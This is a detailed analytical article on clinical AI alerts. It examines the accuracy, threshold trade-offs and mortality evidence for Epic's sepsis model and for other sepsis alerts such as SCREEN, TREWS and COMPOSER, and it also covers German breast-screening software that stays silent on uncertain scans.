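Before the Michigan study, Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The two sides disagreed partly about what should count as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers objects that Epic built its model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare, the public insurer, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency. Undiagnosed patients can meet these criteria, and an alert matters most for them.

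According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic also objected that the Michigan study had used a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives. But the study's threshold, a score of 6, was within Epic's own recommended range.

Two years later Epic made the opposite complaint, that a study had set the threshold too high. The study compared Epic's model at thresholds of 8 to 10 with simpler point scores in five hospitals, including SIRS, which counts basic signs such as temperature and heart rate, and SOFA, which grades how badly the organs are failing. EHRIntelligence reports that Epic's model was more specific at these thresholds but missed more cases and alerted later than SIRS and SOFA. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that most of its customers used a threshold several points lower, and that a lower threshold would give more timely alerts.

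Epic was right both times about the direction of the trade-off, but in its replies it didn't identify a setting that would make version 1 both accurate and early, and nothing in the Michigan results suggests that one exists.

### Version 2

Epic released a new version in 2022. It replaces the fixed weights with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had version 1.

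Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 visits to four American health systems, including the University of Michigan's. To compare the sites, they found the score cutoff at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
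|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 1 ran silently at the same sites, so the comparison is fair. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at thresholds that caught 60% of cases, its PPV was only 7% to 14%. Version 2 was better at every site and every threshold. It also kept most of its accuracy, and a median lead time of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, when Wong and colleagues measured it against the time staff first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

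MetroHealth's separation and base rate are close to those in the first section's worked example. At this hit rate, the formula there gives a PPV of about 21%, and the observed PPV was 20%. MetroHealth had the best separation of the four, but it still had four false alerts for every true one.

A hospital can't copy another's threshold. In the third row, a score of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as 37 at Emory. Version 2 also did worse at the two specialist centres, in Michigan and Oregon, where patients were more complex and often developed sepsis later in their stay. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that Version 1 also performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

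The 60% hit rate also leaves out some patients. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the hit rate there from 60% to about 42%. An early-warning system could hardly have predicted sepsis in patients who arrived with it, but a hospital manager who reads "60% caught" may not realise that these patients were excluded.

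Alert volume remained a problem. Staff who responded to every score above the threshold would handle between 21 and 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. Silencing the alert for eight hours after it fired would have addressed alert fatigue by cutting the total substantially, but it would not have made the remaining alerts more accurate, so the cause of the cry-wolf effect would have remained.

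### The effect of the definition

Wong and colleagues could not rule out a bias that would make the model look more accurate than it is. They used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ trouble and a suspected infection, and they inferred suspicion from staff orders for cultures and antibiotics. Because the alerts were live during the study, an alert could prompt a doctor to order both, which could help a false alarm count as a true one. The number of sepsis cases did not rise after the hospitals installed version 2, which suggests that the effect was small, although version 1 had already been sending alerts.

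Dutta and colleagues avoided this by hiding version 2's scores from clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. They first trained the software on about 250,000 of the group's earlier visits, then had it store scores for 198,494 visits in 2024. They evaluated these scores against three official definitions of sepsis, using for each the threshold that best balanced hits and false alarms.

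| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | Area under the ROC curve | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting to Medicare | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Version 2 best distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it under the SEP-1 definition, but its PPV was little more than half what it was under Sepsis-3, because SEP-1 counts fewer than half as many patients as having sepsis. Epic trained the model to predict Sepsis-3, so its PPV was highest under that definition. The share of a hospital's alerts that are false therefore depends on which definition of sepsis it uses.

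The overall areas in this table also make the task look easier than it is on a ward. In 68% of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Only 0.3% of those visits met the Sepsis-3 definition, and such patients are easy to tell from the seriously ill. Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis, and the area fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which corresponds to a d′ of a little under 1. The best-balanced threshold for them was 18, twice the overall figure of 9. Even at that threshold, 36% of these patients would have triggered an alert, only one in five of those flagged had sepsis, and the alert would have missed 31% of the cases.

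In the silent trial, version 2 did better on the test that version 1 had failed. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before staff ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, the area under the curve for Sepsis-3 did not fall. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, it fell to 0.75. That is a real loss and fits poorly with their statement that they found no significant decline, but 0.75 is still far above version 1's 0.47.

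An analysis by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools and found an average area under the curve of only 0.65 for the sepsis model, which might seem to contradict the results above. Epic told TechTarget that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models, and pointed to the validation at four health systems. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because that validation also found a low PPV and a heavy alert burden.

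### Deaths before and after the alert

Accuracy figures can't show whether an alert helps patients live longer. In its reply to the Michigan study, Epic said that its system had helped save thousands of lives, and cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that found a possible improvement in outcomes with Epic's model, so they are probably referring to the Prisma Health study. They say it compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert, and found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis afterwards. The two figures are compatible if the 4% means percentage points, since a fall in mortality from 10% to 6%, for example, reduces the odds by about 43%.

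Dutta and colleagues doubt the result because the study identified sepsis from billing codes. A campaign against sepsis makes staff look harder for it, so they record milder cases that they would previously have called something else. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis patients, of whom 10 die. If it also records 60 mild cases, and all of those patients survive, its sepsis mortality falls from 10% to about 6% even though no lives were saved. A comparison with patients treated at the same time without the alert would guard against this, provided that the researchers identified sepsis the same way in both groups.

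### What a different threshold would change

The table uses the Michigan figures to estimate how version 1 would have performed at other thresholds. It assumes normal curves with a d′ of 0.51, the value implied by the observed hit rate and false-alarm rate.

| Sepsis cases caught | Stays with an alert | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 16% |
| 33% (the actual threshold of 6) | 18% | 12% |
| 60% | 41% | 10% |
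| 80% | 64% | 8% |

By moving the threshold, the hospital can change the number of alerts sixteenfold, but it can hardly change how often an alert is justified. Catching 60% of cases instead of 33% would find about 690 more patients and produce 8,800 more alerts. About 8% of the additional alerts would be correct, compared with 6.6% if patients were picked at random.

Lowering the threshold makes alerts come earlier, as Epic said. But when the score rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics, that rise can trigger an alert only after the order, however low the threshold is.

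The choice of threshold matters more with version 2 because its scores better separate patients with sepsis from those without. Even so, the PPV at Mass General Brigham never passed 50%, even at scores that few patients reached, while the first section's worked example has a PPV of 71% at its highest threshold. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of 60% might be a reasonable compromise between alert fatigue and better decisions. By the cost formula, a doctor who answers only alerts with at least a 60% chance of being true is treating a needless check as one and a half times as bad as a missed case of sepsis. That target makes sense only if people would stop responding to alerts with a lower PPV.

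Hospitals can also make each alert less work to answer. Wong and colleagues suggest using the score to put patients on a watchlist, then having a bedside nurse or a team meeting sort the true alerts from the false ones. Over a whole stay, version 2 needed only four to eight alerts for each case of sepsis, which may be acceptable if the response is a quick look by a nurse. Ostermayer and colleagues propose testing different thresholds for nurses and doctors. A nurse's check is less disruptive than interrupting a doctor, so nurses could have the lower threshold, and a doctor would hear only about the patients who still worried the nurse.

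## Sepsis alerts whose effect on deaths was measured

An inaccurate sepsis alert can still save lives if it sends a nurse to the right patient an hour sooner, so the only way to tell whether it helps is to compare deaths with and without it. The best comparisons run the software for every patient but hide its alerts from staff in randomly chosen wards or for randomly chosen patients.

### Three bedside signs on 45 wards

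The largest such trial, SCREEN, ran from October 2019 to July 2021 in five Saudi hospitals. Its alert used the quick SOFA score (qSOFA), a far cruder measure than Epic's model. A patient gets one point for a systolic (upper) blood pressure of 100 or less, one for at least 22 breaths a minute, and one for any loss of alertness on a standard scale. The alert fired when the record showed two of the three within 12 hours. Unlike version 1 of Epic's model, qSOFA ignores doctors' orders, so an order for antibiotics could not by itself raise a patient's score.

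*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), the trial's protocol, describes how staff were to handle alerts. The nurse saw a pop-up with instructions to tell the patient's medical team and record that a physician had received the message. The nurse in charge of the ward got a sound and a notice on a handheld device. Physicians who opened the patient's file were asked in another pop-up whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. Answering "yes" silenced the alert for 24 hours and "no" for 12, while "remind me later" brought it back each time the physician opened the file. Managers could see how many alerts each ward had answered and how quickly, and received a report every two weeks. Physicians chose the treatment themselves.

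The researchers divided 45 wards into nine groups of five. For the first two months, the software ran on every ward without showing anyone its alerts. After that, one more group began to see the alerts every two months, in random order, until all 45 wards did. This is called a stepped-wedge design, and it suits hospitals that intend to install an alert everywhere. On wards that could not yet see the alerts, the software still recorded which patients would have triggered one.

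The analysis covered 60,055 patients, 29,442 of whom were admitted to wards where alerts were visible at the time. The figures in the table come from Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials.

| Outcome | Alerts visible | Alerts silent | Adjusted effect of visible alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 15% lower risk |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 14% lower risk |
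| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 12% lower odds |
| Emergency call to the resuscitation team | 1.0% | 0.6% | 24% higher odds |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 20% higher odds |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 30% higher odds |

The raw death rates were nearly equal, so the 15% reduction depends entirely on the adjustment. A stepped-wedge trial needs one because most of its unscreened patients come from the early months and most of its screened patients from the late months. In this trial the pandemic began in between, and Covid-19 was diagnosed at admission in 5.2% of the unscreened patients and 11.8% of the screened ones. The statistical model accounts for such changes by using the months in which some wards had visible alerts and others did not. The estimated reduction in risk was between 7% and 23%, with one death prevented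 per 206 screened admissions, or about 140 deaths in total.

Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* calls the benefit minuscule and criticizes the journal article for not discussing whether it mattered clinically. It bases this on a raw reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or one death per 1,000 patients, but the raw death rate was actually slightly higher in the screened group. The raw comparison is also misleading because it ignores the pandemic. Sensible Medicine is right, though, to object that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor.

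Other figures from the trial make an effect this large hard to accept. Only 14.6% of the screened patients met the qSOFA rule, compared with 17.6% of the unscreened, when more of the screened should have met it if they were sicker on arrival. Nurses may have recorded borderline readings differently once a reading could set off a pop-up, though there is no way to confirm that from the trial.

The visible alerts also changed treatment for too few patients to easily explain the fall in deaths. Within 12 hours of an alert, 14.4% of patients with visible alerts got an order for intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8% of those with silent alerts. Lactate tests were ordered for 14.2% and 10.3%, respectively. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that, after adjustment, patients with visible alerts were 2.17 times as likely to get fluids. Across both treatment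 and testing, the visible alerts led to about 500 additional orders among the 4,299 screened patients who triggered an alert. If these orders explained all 140 prevented deaths, more than one in four of them would have had to save a life.

Antibiotics don't explain the lower mortality. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality*, a summary of the trial, reports that orders for them did not rise significantly in the first 12 hours, probably because many patients were already taking them. Over the whole ward stay, 80.8% of the screened patients with alerts started a new antibiotic, compared with 72.2% of those with silent alerts. This may have contributed to the extra *C. difficile* infections, which often follow antibiotic treatment. The summary suggests that better communication between nurses and doctors may have helped, which hospital records would mostly miss. It also notes that mortality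 fell in patients with and without a documented infection. The alert may therefore have worked as a general warning that a patient was getting worse, but an error in adjusting for the pandemic would produce the same pattern.

SCREEN is still the best evidence that a sepsis alert can reduce deaths. Its wards started using the alert in random order, and the trial counted deaths among everyone admitted. Diagnosing more mild cases therefore could not have lowered the death rate artificially, as it may have done in the Prisma Health study of Epic's model.

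### A more accurate alert with no effect

Researchers at Stanford randomised individual patients. To limit alert fatigue, they had adjusted an earlier alert to raise its positive predictive value (PPV) above 60%. The adjusted alert required at least one sign of suspected infection, one sign of organ trouble and three basic signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast heart rate. Chart reviewers put its PPV at 61%, about five times that of Epic's first model at Michigan.

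The system paged an experienced nurse who helped with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. It also paged the patient's doctors if they were on a medical team. The hospital had trained its staff to go to the bedside, assess the patient and agree on the next step, and the nurse could order blood cultures if the doctors were unavailable. After an alert, the system sent no further alerts about that patient for 48 hours.

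Among the 595 patients with a live alert, 35.0% got a new antibiotic order within three hours, compared with 36.7% of the 528 whose alert was silent. Within 30 days, 6.2% of the live-alert group and 6.8% of the silent-alert group died in hospital. Fluids, lactate tests, transfers to intensive care and length of stay did not differ reliably either.

One reason is that about two-thirds of the patients were already on broad-spectrum antibiotics when the alert fired. The hospital had run earlier campaigns on sepsis, so its doctors were quick to treat it. In a survey of doctors whose patients did have severe sepsis, 58% said the alert had not captured a real change in the patient's condition. Only two of these 26 doctors gave the recommended volume of fluid, mostly because the others worried about giving too much. A pager message also had no room for a recommendation.

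The hospital's quality committee ended randomisation early to give everyone the alert, so the trial had 1,123 patients instead of the planned 3,000. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in mortality runs from about 3.5 percentage points lower with the alert to 2.3 points higher. A 15% reduction like SCREEN's would be only one point here, so the trial could easily have missed it. The result for antibiotics is firmer, since an increase of more than about four points is unlikely.

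Smaller trials have had mixed results. Two in intensive care, with 442 and 417 patients, found no benefit, according to a protocol by Arabi and colleagues. In another, with 142 patients, hospital mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower in the group whose staff got machine-learning alerts on top of the standard ones. That is a difference of roughly nine deaths, with about 70 patients in each group. A trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients found that 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arrival with a machine-learning alert, and about 60% without it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews this trial with studies of two other systems, TREWS and COMPOSER, and finds significant benefits for patients in two of the three. The TREWS and COMPOSER studies both reported fewer deaths, so the Thai trial must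 be the exception.

A small randomised study at a single centre also tested Epic's model. Patients whose staff used its score had more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks than the other patients, but other hospitals have not repeated the result.

### Why pooled studies look better

Reviews that combine many studies report larger benefits than SCREEN did. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies with 19,580 patients and found that alerts were associated with lower mortality, shorter stays, and faster fluids, cultures, lactate tests and antibiotics. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, which also covers wards and intensive care, found a 29% lower risk of death with alerts, almost twice the reduction in SCREEN.

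The broader review combined six randomised studies with 30 non-randomised ones in a Bayesian analysis, which can let weaker evidence shift the estimate drawn from stronger evidence. Many non-randomised studies of sepsis alerts compare patients before and after a hospital introduced one. Arabi and colleagues point out that such studies reported large falls in mortality even when treatment had improved only modestly. They suspect that staff record milder cases of sepsis once an alert is in use, as may have happened at Prisma Health.

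The broader review also found a 44% lower risk of death with machine-learning alerts and a 27% lower risk with rule-based ones. The difference may not be due to the models, because the two kinds were tested in different hospitals, in different years and with different study designs, and a hospital that installs a machine-learning system may put more effort into sepsis care generally. Randomising wards between a simple rule and a model would show whether the model prevents more deaths.

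### TREWS and the patients whose alerts doctors confirmed

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, scores patients continuously and asks a clinician to evaluate each alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that at one hospital TREWS replaced a rule-based pop-up of the kind that staff often ignore. Doctors or advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts. At one large hospital system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

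The mortality result comes from 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Their first antibiotic order also came 1.85 hours earlier. Scientific American reported that the algorithm had cut hospital deaths from sepsis by 18%. The senior researcher, Suchi Saria, founded and runs Bayesian Health, a company that develops such algorithms.

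The study doesn't fully support that headline. TREWS was on for all 6,877 patients, so the study compares patients whose alert got a prompt response with patients whose alert did not. Patients were not randomly assigned to these groups. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for septic patients who had complex cases or unusual symptoms, and such patients may also be more likely to die regardless of the software.

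Comparing patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed with the rest can make a useless alert appear to save lives. Suppose that 1,000 patients have sepsis and the alert helps none of them. 700 have typical symptoms and a 12% risk of death, and 300 have unusual symptoms and a 25% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 70% of the alerts for typical patients and 30% of the alerts for unusual patients. About 14.0% of the patients with confirmed alerts then die, compared with 18.5% of the rest. The alert appears to lower mortality by 4.5 percentage points, more than the TREWS study reported.

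The TREWS researchers adjusted for differences between patients, which removes the part of this bias that appears in the record but not the part that only the clinician at the bedside could see. Factors related to the provider had the strongest link with whether an alert was adopted, and a doctor who responds within three hours may have a quieter shift or more experience. The bias could also make TREWS look less helpful than it is, if clinicians respond fastest to patients who are visibly dying. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* likewise treats the result as an association, because nobody randomised the response.

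The study is useful evidence that clinicians will respond to a machine-learning alert, and that prompt responses are associated with prompt treatment. It can't be used to estimate how many patients would have died without TREWS. Its figures are also getting old, since the hospital where staff were interviewed was already using the system in 2018.

### COMPOSER and the label "indeterminate"

COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction algorithm developed at the University of California San Diego, can decline to give a prediction. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues designed it to reduce false alarms caused by wrong or missing data and by patients unlike those in its training data (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021).

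COMPOSER uses a neural network to estimate the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours, based on a patient's test results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and medication. A separate check tests whether the patient's data resemble the training data. It uses conformal prediction, which typically scores how unusual each new case is and ranks it against the scores of known cases. A case more unusual than, say, 95% of them would count as unfamiliar. COMPOSER labels such a patient "indeterminate" and raises no alert. Otherwise, the risk score determines whether an alert fires. A heart rate typed as 700 instead of 70 could produce a very high risk score, but the check would probably reject the case.

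This differs from showing advice only above a confidence cutoff. A model can be highly confident about a patient unlike any in its training data, and a cutoff based on confidence alone would still show that prediction.

The developers reported that the label cut false alarms by 75%. Suppose a system without it raises 100 alerts, of which 20 are true. Removing three-quarters of the 80 false ones would raise the PPV from 20% to 50%. But if the label also hid five of the true alerts, the PPV would be 43%, and a quarter of the patients the system had caught would get no warning. A hospital therefore needs to know both how many false alarms the label prevents and how many septic patients it sets aside. It also has to decide what staff see, because a nurse may take "unknown" to mean "safe" if the screen is blank for both low-risk and indeterminate patients.

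*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of COMPOSER that looks for more evidence when a patient's risk score falls in an uncertain middle band. A simple cutoff would only show or hide the alert. In this band, the PPV was low and barely rose with the score. For these patients, a large language model considers 19 conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as heart failure and blood clots in the lung.

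### Five months in San Diego

The university's two emergency departments switched on an earlier version in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared the next 145 days with the 705 days before. The alert went to nurses, who open patients' charts often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and not see an alert for hours. Nurses chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" in more than half of their responses and closed only 5.9% of alerts without choosing a response.

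Of the 1,152 sepsis patients treated after the switch, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model based on the earlier trend and patients' characteristics predicted 11.4% without COMPOSER (95% range 9.8% to 13.0%). Boussina and colleagues calculate that 22 more patients survived than expected. The share of patients who got all the recommended early treatments rose to 53.4%, about five percentage points above the prediction.

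More than half of the estimated gain depends on the prediction that mortality would have risen. In the earlier period 10.3% of sepsis patients died, and the drop from that level was 0.8 points, or about nine patients. Mortality fell significantly at one of the two hospitals, which serves many patients with little access to care elsewhere, but not at the other, a specialist hospital.

The number of recorded sepsis patients also increased, from about 7.2 a day before the switch to 7.9 after it. Multiplying by the death rates gives about 0.74 sepsis deaths a day before and 0.75 after. The death rate among sepsis patients therefore fell after the switch, but the number of sepsis deaths per day did not. This could be because the alert led staff to test and treat more mild cases, which then met the definition of sepsis. However, patients in the two periods had the same median organ-failure score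 and median lactate level when sepsis began, which counts against this explanation. The later period also ran from December to April, when infections are common, so a winter rise in cases may have hidden a real benefit.

Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group from the same months, because both departments used the alert. They also did not measure harm to patients who got antibiotics without having sepsis.

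### What the alerts had in common

| Alert | How the researchers compared deaths | How staff responded | Difference in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN's qSOFA rule | Wards switched on in random order | 72% of physicians and 73% of nurses acknowledged it | 15% lower risk after adjustment, no raw difference |
| Stanford's rule | Patients randomised | No increase in antibiotic orders | No reliable difference, small trial |
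| TREWS | Prompt confirmation versus none or late | Clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts | 18.7% lower risk after adjustment |
| COMPOSER | Before versus after | Nurses answered about 94% of alerts | 17% lower than predicted |

The three alerts linked to fewer deaths each went to a particular person and called for a particular response, which nurses or doctors mostly carried out. The commentary on TREWS credits its developers for involving nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start. But Stanford's alert also came with trained staff, an agreed response and a long pause before it could repeat, and it had no measurable effect, so these features may be necessary but were not enough.

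The alerts associated with fewer deaths were also infrequent for each staff member. COMPOSER produced 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, and nurses' responses stayed steady over the five months. On an average SCREEN ward, about ten patients a month triggered alerts, with a median of three each, or roughly one alert a day for the whole ward. Staff have time to check false alerts at that rate, so alert fatigue is less of a danger than with a bedside monitor that sounds every few minutes.

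PPV did not predict benefit for these two alerts. The Stanford alert was right 61% of the time and had no visible effect. The summary of SCREEN suggests that physicians judged sepsis present in only about a third of the cases its rule flagged, and deaths were lower after adjustment. Two alerts are far too few to establish a pattern, and the hospitals differed in many other ways. Even so, PPV alone might be a poor guide to an alert's benefit, because it also counts correct alerts about patients who are already being treated.

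The share of alerts that are both true and new to the staff matters more. At Michigan, one in 38 alerts from Epic's first model was both. At Stanford, about a third of patients were not yet on antibiotics, so about one alert in five was both true and new if that proportion was the same for true and false alerts. The share of such alerts will be lower wherever staff already recognise sepsis quickly, which may be why COMPOSER's benefit appeared at only one of its two hospitals.

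An alert's own effect is hard to isolate because other changes come with it. In *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock*, a hospital combined an alert based partly on qSOFA with two weeks of training and a dedicated team. A nurse had to assess the patient within five minutes of the alert, and the core team had to reach the bedside within 15. If patients do better under such a programme, the team may have contributed more than the software. SCREEN ran a sepsis awareness campaign in all five hospitals from the start, including on wards with silent alerts, so its comparison largely removes the effect of the campaign. However, it can't separate the effect of the alert from that of the reminders, dashboards and reports that came with it.

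None of these studies compared two thresholds for the same alert. SCREEN's rule required two points out of three. Requiring one point would have flagged many more patients and requiring three far fewer, and nobody knows which threshold would have prevented the most deaths.

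## Breast-screening AI that stays silent on uncertain scans

Sepsis alerts draw attention to patients whom staff may not be thinking about. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, is already looking at the case, so software can only add an opinion. In Germany's national screening programme, some radiologists already use a gated system, which gives an opinion when its score is very low or very high and none on roughly two scans in five. Earlier software marked most scans and did little good.

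### Marks on most scans

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a scan for the radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998, and Medicare raised its payments for it in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

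*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) tested one system on 120 mammograms that radiologists had originally passed as normal. Of these, 31 came from women whose cancer appeared before their next screening. The software made an average of 2.8 marks per woman and marked the scans of 73 of the 89 women without cancer, so a radiologist learned almost nothing from the presence of a mark.

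Nineteen radiologists then read the scans with and without the marks. With the marks, they detected 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. Their d′ was about 0.5 in both conditions, so the marks made them more likely to suspect cancer but no better at telling it from healthy tissue.

In routine screening, a mark was even less likely to be a cancer, because cancer is much rarer there. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, at best, the software would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. They compared 495,818 American mammograms that radiologists read with the software between 2003 and 2009 against 129,807 that they read without it, and found no gain. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. The false-alarm rate was about 8.5% either way, and radiologists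 found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both groups. An older study of American clinics, which *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* summarises, had found that the software made radiologists less accurate overall.

Among the 107 radiologists who read scans both with and without the software, the hit rate was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup, but reliance on the software could explain the lower rate. They cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. Although radiologists had to dismiss nearly every mark, they may still have assumed that unmarked areas were normal.

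### Choosing two cutoffs

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed that software should advise only where it is confident. The program gives each scan a score from 0 to 1. It treats scans below a lower cutoff as normal and scans above an upper cutoff as suspicious. The radiologist decides on the scans in between without help.

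The team worked with 1.2 million past scans from German screening. They tried several pairs of cutoffs on part of this data to find the pair that most improved a radiologist's hit rate without adding false alarms. With the pair they chose, 97% of the cancers scored above the lower cutoff and 98% of the healthy women scored below the upper one. They then simulated the results on 82,851 scans from two other screening sites.

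| Who decides | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Scans correctly tagged normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 6.6% | – |
| Software alone, one cutoff | 84.6% | 8.7% | – |
| Both, cutoffs at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 4.1% | 74% |
| Both, cutoffs at 97% and 98% (chosen) | 89.8% | 5.7% | 63% |
| Both, cutoffs at 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 9.0% | 45% |

When it had to judge every scan, the software had lower sensitivity and specificity than the average radiologist. On the scans where it was confident, its area under the ROC curve was 0.98, so it could safely judge those and leave the rest to radiologists. The choice of cutoffs still involves a trade-off. Cutoffs at 99% and 95% would catch six more of every 100 cancers than one radiologist does, but would also flag 2.4 more of every 100 healthy women.

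The simulation assumed that radiologists accept every confident call the software makes, right or wrong. It also included only cancers found by screening, so at least one of the two radiologists who read each scan had flagged them. It could therefore show the software catching cancers that one radiologist missed, but not cancers that both missed. Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software, paid for the study and employed several of its researchers.

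For use in clinics, the developers calibrated the cutoffs on past scans so that the software would tag about 60% of scans as normal and raise an alert on about 1.5%. Setting cutoffs by volume resembles the limit that plant engineers put on alarms per hour, although here accuracy was also tested.

### The safety net in use

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) tested the system in the PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The study included 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites, between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each scan independently. If either finds a scan suspicious, they discuss it at a consensus conference with a head radiologist, who may recall the woman for further tests.

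The software adds a "normal" tag to the radiologist's worklist before reading starts. On a scan it rates highly suspicious, it shows an alert only if the radiologist has read the scan and called it unsuspicious. The alert outlines the suspicious area, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. The developers call this the safety net. A radiologist who has already spotted the problem gets no alert, so the design removes most of the correct alerts that would add nothing new.

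The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the software. The upper cutoff flagged 3,959 of their scans, and alerts appeared for 2,233 of these. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts. Of those women, 541 were recalled, and the recalls found 204 cancers, or about one for every 11 alerts shown. Radiologists saw about nine alerts per 1,000 women, whereas the older software made thousands of marks for the same number.

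Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts. This may not be a cry-wolf effect, because they could look at the image again and most alerts were false. They spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net scans and 30 seconds on scans with no advice, which suggests that they were not just clicking the alerts away. Whether they were right to reject 1,156 alerts depends on how many of those women later developed cancer, which Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out by following them for two to three years.

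They also write that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. This is probably too strong, because the other radiologist may have flagged some of them independently, and a single suspicious reading is enough to send a scan to a consensus conference.

The "normal" tag appeared on 154,891 scans in the AI group, and radiologists found cancer in 20 of them, or about one in 7,700. They read these scans in a median of 16 seconds. They may have read quickly partly because they relied on the tag and partly because healthy scans are quicker to read. These effects can't be separated because the study had no reading times for radiologists working without the software. If radiologists skimmed the tagged scans, they may have missed cancers that only later screening will reveal.

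Radiologists can also learn something from the software's silence. They found cancer in 1,659 of the 105,848 scans without a tag, or one in 64, so a woman whose scan is untagged is nearly two and a half times as likely to have cancer as the average woman. If the radiologist then calls the scan normal and no alert follows, this second silence is mildly reassuring, because it means that the score was not in the top 1.5%. Unlike a simple alarm, the software has two kinds of silence, and a radiologist who treats both as an all-clear would be wrong about the first.

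### Which scans the radiologists chose

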